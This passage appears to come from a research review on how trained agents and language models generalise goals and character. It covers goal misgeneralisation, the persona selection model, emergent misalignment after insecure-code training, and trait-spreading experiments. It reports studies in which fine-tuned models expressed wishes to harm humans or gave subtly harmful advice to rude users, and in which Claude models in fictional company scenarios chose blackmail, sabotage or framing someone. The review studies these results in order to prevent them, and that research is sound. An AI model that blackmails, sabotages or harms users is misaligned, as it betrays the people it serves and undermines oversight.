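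Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks whose combination of goal and rules had not appeared in training. It earned some reward on its first attempt at 88% of them. They also compared it with a version of AdA given extra training on the test tasks. With no change to its weights, AdA reached at least about 80% of that version's reward on 40% of tasks at the first attempt and on 72% by the thirteenth, though it had never had more than six attempts at a task during training. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

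Bauer and colleagues report that performance improved steadily with richer training tasks, larger networks and longer memory. This fits the second half of Prediction 3 but does not test it directly. A new combination can pair a familiar kind of goal with familiar rules, and much of what AdA discovers in its early attempts is how the world works, not what its goal is. The test tasks also came from the same distribution as the training tasks, like the newly drawn weight vectors in the regression experiments.

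An enormous set of tasks could still leave out the variation that matters. If the goal object were beside a wall in every one of $10^{40}$ tasks, an agent might learn to look for walls, as in CoinRun. One version of AdA's training chose tasks by estimated regret to find ones of suitable difficulty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later showed that similar methods can also correct a wrong goal, and that editing levels can add variation that the original set lacked.

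### Verdicts on the four predictions

Prediction 1 has the strongest support. Agents trained on huge numbers of levels kept the wrong goal when those levels did not distinguish it from the right one, and changing the levels corrected the goal in several games. However, ordinary training can also fail when levels that distinguish the two goals exist but are rare, so the prediction needs to be amended. The share of such levels needed ranged from 2% or less in CoinRun to about 10% in two of the maze games, and the theory doesn't explain the difference.

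Prediction 2 is partly right. A learner's bias favours some goals over others, and Brown and Young show that researchers can measure it in some agents and use it to predict other agents' preferences. But the bias depends on the particular colours and shapes, differs between parts of one network, and changes with earlier training. The evidence conflicts on how much it varies with the random seed. Repeating Brown and Young's experiment with many seeds for each sequence of goals would show how consistent the bias is.

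Prediction 3 remains largely untested. AdA shows that agents trained on a very wide range of tasks can handle new ones, but none of these experiments trains agents on different numbers of goals, from a handful to thousands, and tests each agent on new goals. So there is no threshold curve for goals like the one Raventós and colleagues found for regression tasks, and no estimate of how many training goals would be enough.

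Prediction 4 has only indirect support, mainly from the agent that kept following a misleading partner. None of these experiments tested an agent in the delivery robot's situation, where a new customer cared about noise.

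## Goals and character in language models: the evidence

Brown and Young's maze agents began with random weights, so their preferences came from the network's design and the goals they had already learned. A language model has had much more training by the time developers train it towards a goal. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text by many writers. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to respond as a helpful assistant. Pretraining text describes many people and characters with different aims, so the model may have a prior over goals before post-training starts.

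### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a version of this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They argue that predicting how a story or a forum argument continues requires modeling the beliefs and aims of the people in it, so pretraining teaches a network many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

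Post-training concerns one character, *the Assistant*, whose replies the network generates. The formal version of the persona selection model starts with a distribution over hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like. Each training example, an input paired with a response, raises the weight of hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that response and lowers the weight of the others. The result of post-training is still a distribution, which the contents of a conversation can shift further.

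An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the Assistant might be any of three programmers. When a user asks for ordinary code, a conscientious programmer writes insecure code 1% of the time, a careless one 20%, and a malicious one 80%. Developers then train the network on examples of insecure code.

| Character | Before training | After 1 example | After 2 examples | After 5 examples |
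| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientious | 90% | 26% | 1% | about 0 |
| Careless | 9% | 51% | 36% | 1% |
| Malicious | 1% | 23% | 63% | 99% |

One example mostly suggests carelessness, but after a few, malice becomes the more likely explanation. Suppose also that the malicious programmer expresses a wish to harm people in half of conversations about the future, and the other two never do. The rate of such statements then rises from 0.5% to about 50% after five examples, even though all five are about code.

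### Narrow training with broad effects

Marks and colleagues recount a 2025 example of this kind of spread, in which Betley and colleagues trained a language model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. The model went on to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds could answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, stating, for example, that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889.

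The bird experiment is useful because old bird names are harmless. A general weakening of the model's safety training wouldn't explain why its answers began to read as if they were written in the 19th century. The persona selection model explains both results in the same way. A writer who uses those names probably lived in the 19th century, and a programmer who plants security flaws without being asked is more likely than most to wish people harm.

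In a sharper test, the user explicitly asks for insecure code, and training on the same code no longer causes broad misalignment. In the three-programmer example, suppose all three would write insecure code 90% of the time on request. Each example then multiplies their odds by 1, so the probabilities stay at 90%, 9% and 1% however many examples there are. The examples give no evidence about character, just as CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end give no evidence about the agent's goal.

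In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set). They found several patterns of activity associated with misaligned personas, of which the "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning drew on a kind of character the network already represented. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns from pretraining may be easier for researchers to find than patterns that post-training creates.

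The Bayesian calculation predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. Wang et al. found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour. Bayes' rule weights early and late examples equally, so a small final batch should not cancel a much larger harmful one unless each harmless example carries far more evidence. The calculation also reaches near certainty after five examples, while models trained on thousands often show the new behaviour only some of the time.

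Even a well-established character can be unstable in conversation. A study from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, concluded that post-training moves models towards the region of "persona space" associated with the Assistant but only loosely tethers them to it. Emotional conversations, for instance, could move a model's internal activity away from that region.

### How far a trait spreads

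The persona selection model predicts that a trait learned in one domain will appear in others, but not how often. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in five language models from four families, each with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained the models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, then asked them for advice on other subjects, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. In a parallel experiment, they trained models to flatter users excessively on legal or medical questions.

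They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the length of training and several other settings, so some models learned the trait much more strongly than others. The rates of the trait in the two domains followed a regular pattern:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of responses that show the trait in each domain. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the *probit*, converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For illustration, if $a$ were −0.5 and $b$ were 0.6, models that give unsafe medical advice in 16%, 50% and 84% of responses would give unsafe advice in the new domain in about 14%, 31% and 54% of responses.

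For each pair of domains, the five models fell close to a single line. The line for medical advice and home repairs accounted for 97% of the variation in transformed rates. Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's behaviour from a line fitted to the other four. The median $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was a clear exception in one pair. Its slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

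The shared lines are good evidence that the learner has a consistent bias. They also suggest that ordinary training settings give developers limited control over how far a trait spreads. In the 14-billion-parameter model, changing the strength of weight decay changed the slope for unsafe advice by at most 0.13. Such changes mostly moved models along the line, so they reduced the trait's spread only by also weakening it in the trained domain.

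Changing which layers could learn had a larger effect. When training adjusted only the first three layers, the slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when it adjusted only the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in 48 of 50 comparisons. Both groups of models learned from the same examples, so the difference must come from how the network learns. A theory based only on the evidence the examples provide about the Assistant's character can't explain it. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, which was about as common in new domains as in the trained one.

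### Quirks learned from stories

Another experiment transferred a behaviour that no familiar character displays. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned language models on short synthetic stories about people helping one another. The helper was polite and useful in half the stories and dismissive in the other half. In some stories, the helper abruptly began talking about animals when another character told them not to do something. Helpful characters talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows, and a second set of stories swapped the animals.

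When users in ordinary conversations told the trained model not to do something, it mentioned the helpful characters' animal about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' animal about 10% of the time. When a system prompt, an instruction that sets the model's role, called for a dismissive assistant, the model mentioned the dismissive characters' animal more often than the helpful characters' animal. The model had learned both habits and linked each to a type of character.

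The same work tested traits with more serious consequences. One set of 6,000 stories included 100 in which a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after someone insulted them. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with a rude user.

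Preferences transferred even when no character stated them. In some stories, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the helper's body language suggested a dislike of them. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The same training also shifted its choices between logic puzzles and comforting books or films, neither of which appeared in the stories.

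*Story Imprinting* suggests that these results may conflict with the persona selection model. In most of the experiments, each training example was a user's request for a story followed by the story. An assistant of any character might write such a story when asked, so the example should reveal little about the Assistant, much like insecure code that a user requested. The stories also contained only humans, yet the trained model still identified itself as an AI. And pretraining probably didn't provide a persona that talks about bees when told not to do something, for the model to select.

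A better explanation is that the stories changed what the network had learned about people in general. If helpful people talk about bees in certain situations, a helpful assistant probably does too. In empirical Bayes terms, new examples from the population changed the estimated prior, and the Assistant's expected behaviour changed with it. This explanation is still Bayesian, but it drops the assumption that later training only shifts weight among a fixed set of characters.

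The effect can also reveal which people the network treats as similar to the Assistant. In one test, the stories differed only in whether a mug, sweatshirt or similar object linked the helper to an elite university. The trained model adopted the elite-university characters' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other characters' quirk in 21.7%. Nobody had specified this resemblance in the Assistant's training, and a developer probably would not have guessed it.

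### Changing the prior during pretraining

If character depends so much on the prior, developers could try to change the prior. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added an assistant with chosen values to the pretraining text. A language model read the opening of each selected document and wrote a first-person reflection on it, following a written list of principles that the researchers called a constitution. They inserted the reflections into 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the total, each after a marker that also introduced the assistant's replies in post-training. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

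Pretraining included the reflections throughout for some networks and only in the final stage for others. All then had the same post-training. The larger networks had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens.

Networks trained on the reflections from the start followed the constitution more closely. They also chose the misaligned option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other networks ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding the reflections only at the end had little effect on any of these measures, but it improved resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests) at least as much as adding them from the start.

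The early and late versions learned from the same words in a different order, which would make no difference to a Bayesian learner. A simple preference for recent data can't explain the results either, because early exposure mattered more for values and late exposure more for jailbreaks. The lasting influence of early training resembles that seen in the maze agents that kept pursuing features of their first goal.

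The advantage of starting early grew with scale, from about 4 percentage points on the dilemmas for a network with 1.7 billion weights to 19 points for the larger one. The larger network also trained on five times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and data. Both networks are tiny by current standards, and the test of values measured which answer the network assigned a higher probability, not what it would do as an agent. The benefits shrank when the post-training answers came from ordinary data sets instead of ones that matched the new persona.

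### Advice, principles and refusals

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied the same problem in much larger models. Its main tests put a Claude model in charge of a task in a fictional company and gave it a chance to serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the chance in 22% of cases.

Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of conversations, while these tests required the model to act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that where safety training had left gaps, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. They found more misbehaviour when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation because the safety training was about Claude.

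They compared several ways to improve the model's behaviour:

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar refusals with ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

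In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, so the examples looked unlike the test. But they worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

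The quality of the answers mattered as much as the subject. To produce the advice data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The experiment therefore shows only that carefully reasoned advice worked better than refusals, not that advice in general does.

The three-programmer example suggests why a model learns so little from plain refusals. One piece of insecure code multiplies the odds of "malicious" over "conscientious" by 80. A piece of secure code divides them by only about 5, because even the malicious programmer writes secure code 20% of the time. Ordinary good behaviour is no evidence against a character that behaves well except when someone threatens to shut it down. A refusal in a test-like situation rules out more, but it still fits a character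 that has only learned to recognise such tests. That character is less likely to explain why blackmail is wrong, so an answer that does is stronger evidence about the model's values.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. None of the stories targeted the tests. In one experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But even after this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

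Other researchers at the company are less optimistic about such training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is also one of the three authors of the persona selection model, so these doubts come from one of its proponents. They are compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which tested many data sets and reported which ones generalised. Some training does affect behaviour in situations very different from those it covered, but developers still have to find out by experiment which training does.

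### Variety in training environments

Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly in reinforcement learning. Their original environments covered many topics, but nearly all consisted of a harmful request with little or no system prompt. In a second version, they kept the users' requests the same but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools that were never useful for the request. Adding these environments to the mix made the model's behaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improve slightly but significantly faster.

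This result supports the prediction that the kind of variation matters. The new environments varied the setting, which had hardly changed before and was different in the tests, but didn't add harmful requests. The experiment didn't vary the number of environments across a wide range, so it doesn't show whether there is a threshold like the one in regression. It also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't show which of them helped.

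A model that improves on unfamiliar tasks hasn't necessarily changed its goals. If it learns from thousands of programming environments, it may solve new programming problems because it has become more capable. Marks and colleagues give the example of the special syntax for operating software tools. No character in the pretraining text knows this syntax, so models have to learn it in post-training, and learning it need not change the Assistant's values. Mistakes don't necessarily reveal a model's goals either. A model that claims 9.11 is larger than 9.9 probably does so because it lacks an ability, even if it has the goal of being right.

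A test for a change in goals has to offer a choice that the model is able to make either way, such as whether to use blackmail. Minder and colleagues measured general abilities separately and found them largely unchanged, which makes it more likely that their networks' different choices reflected values. Kutasov and colleagues warn that safety training may not keep up as developers rapidly add environments that teach new abilities. Safety data designed for simple conversations may not cover the situations in which models use those abilities.

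### Why nobody can count the tasks in a text corpus

Training on text, unlike the regression experiments, does not start from a known list of tasks. An 1880 guide to birds is a sample from a subject, a period, a genre and one author's habits, and any of these could be the hidden parameter that defines the task. The bird-name experiment suggests that a network can respond to the period when a person might notice only the subject.

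Even when researchers generate the training text themselves, it is unclear how many tasks it contains. The 6,000 stories about sabotage came from 140 everyday scenarios and were of two kinds, with and without an insult, so they could count as 2, 140 or 6,000 tasks. The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* all express one persona but respond to 51.4 million documents. They could count as one task if the task is to learn the persona, or as many millions if it is to apply the persona to a document.

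Counting the tasks in a corpus requires a rule for when two tasks are different enough to count separately. Shi and colleagues had such a rule for families of mathematical functions, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between two personas or between two writers' aims. A useful measure would have to reflect the differences that the network itself learns. Until researchers have one, they can't say whether a corpus lies above or below a task-diversity threshold.
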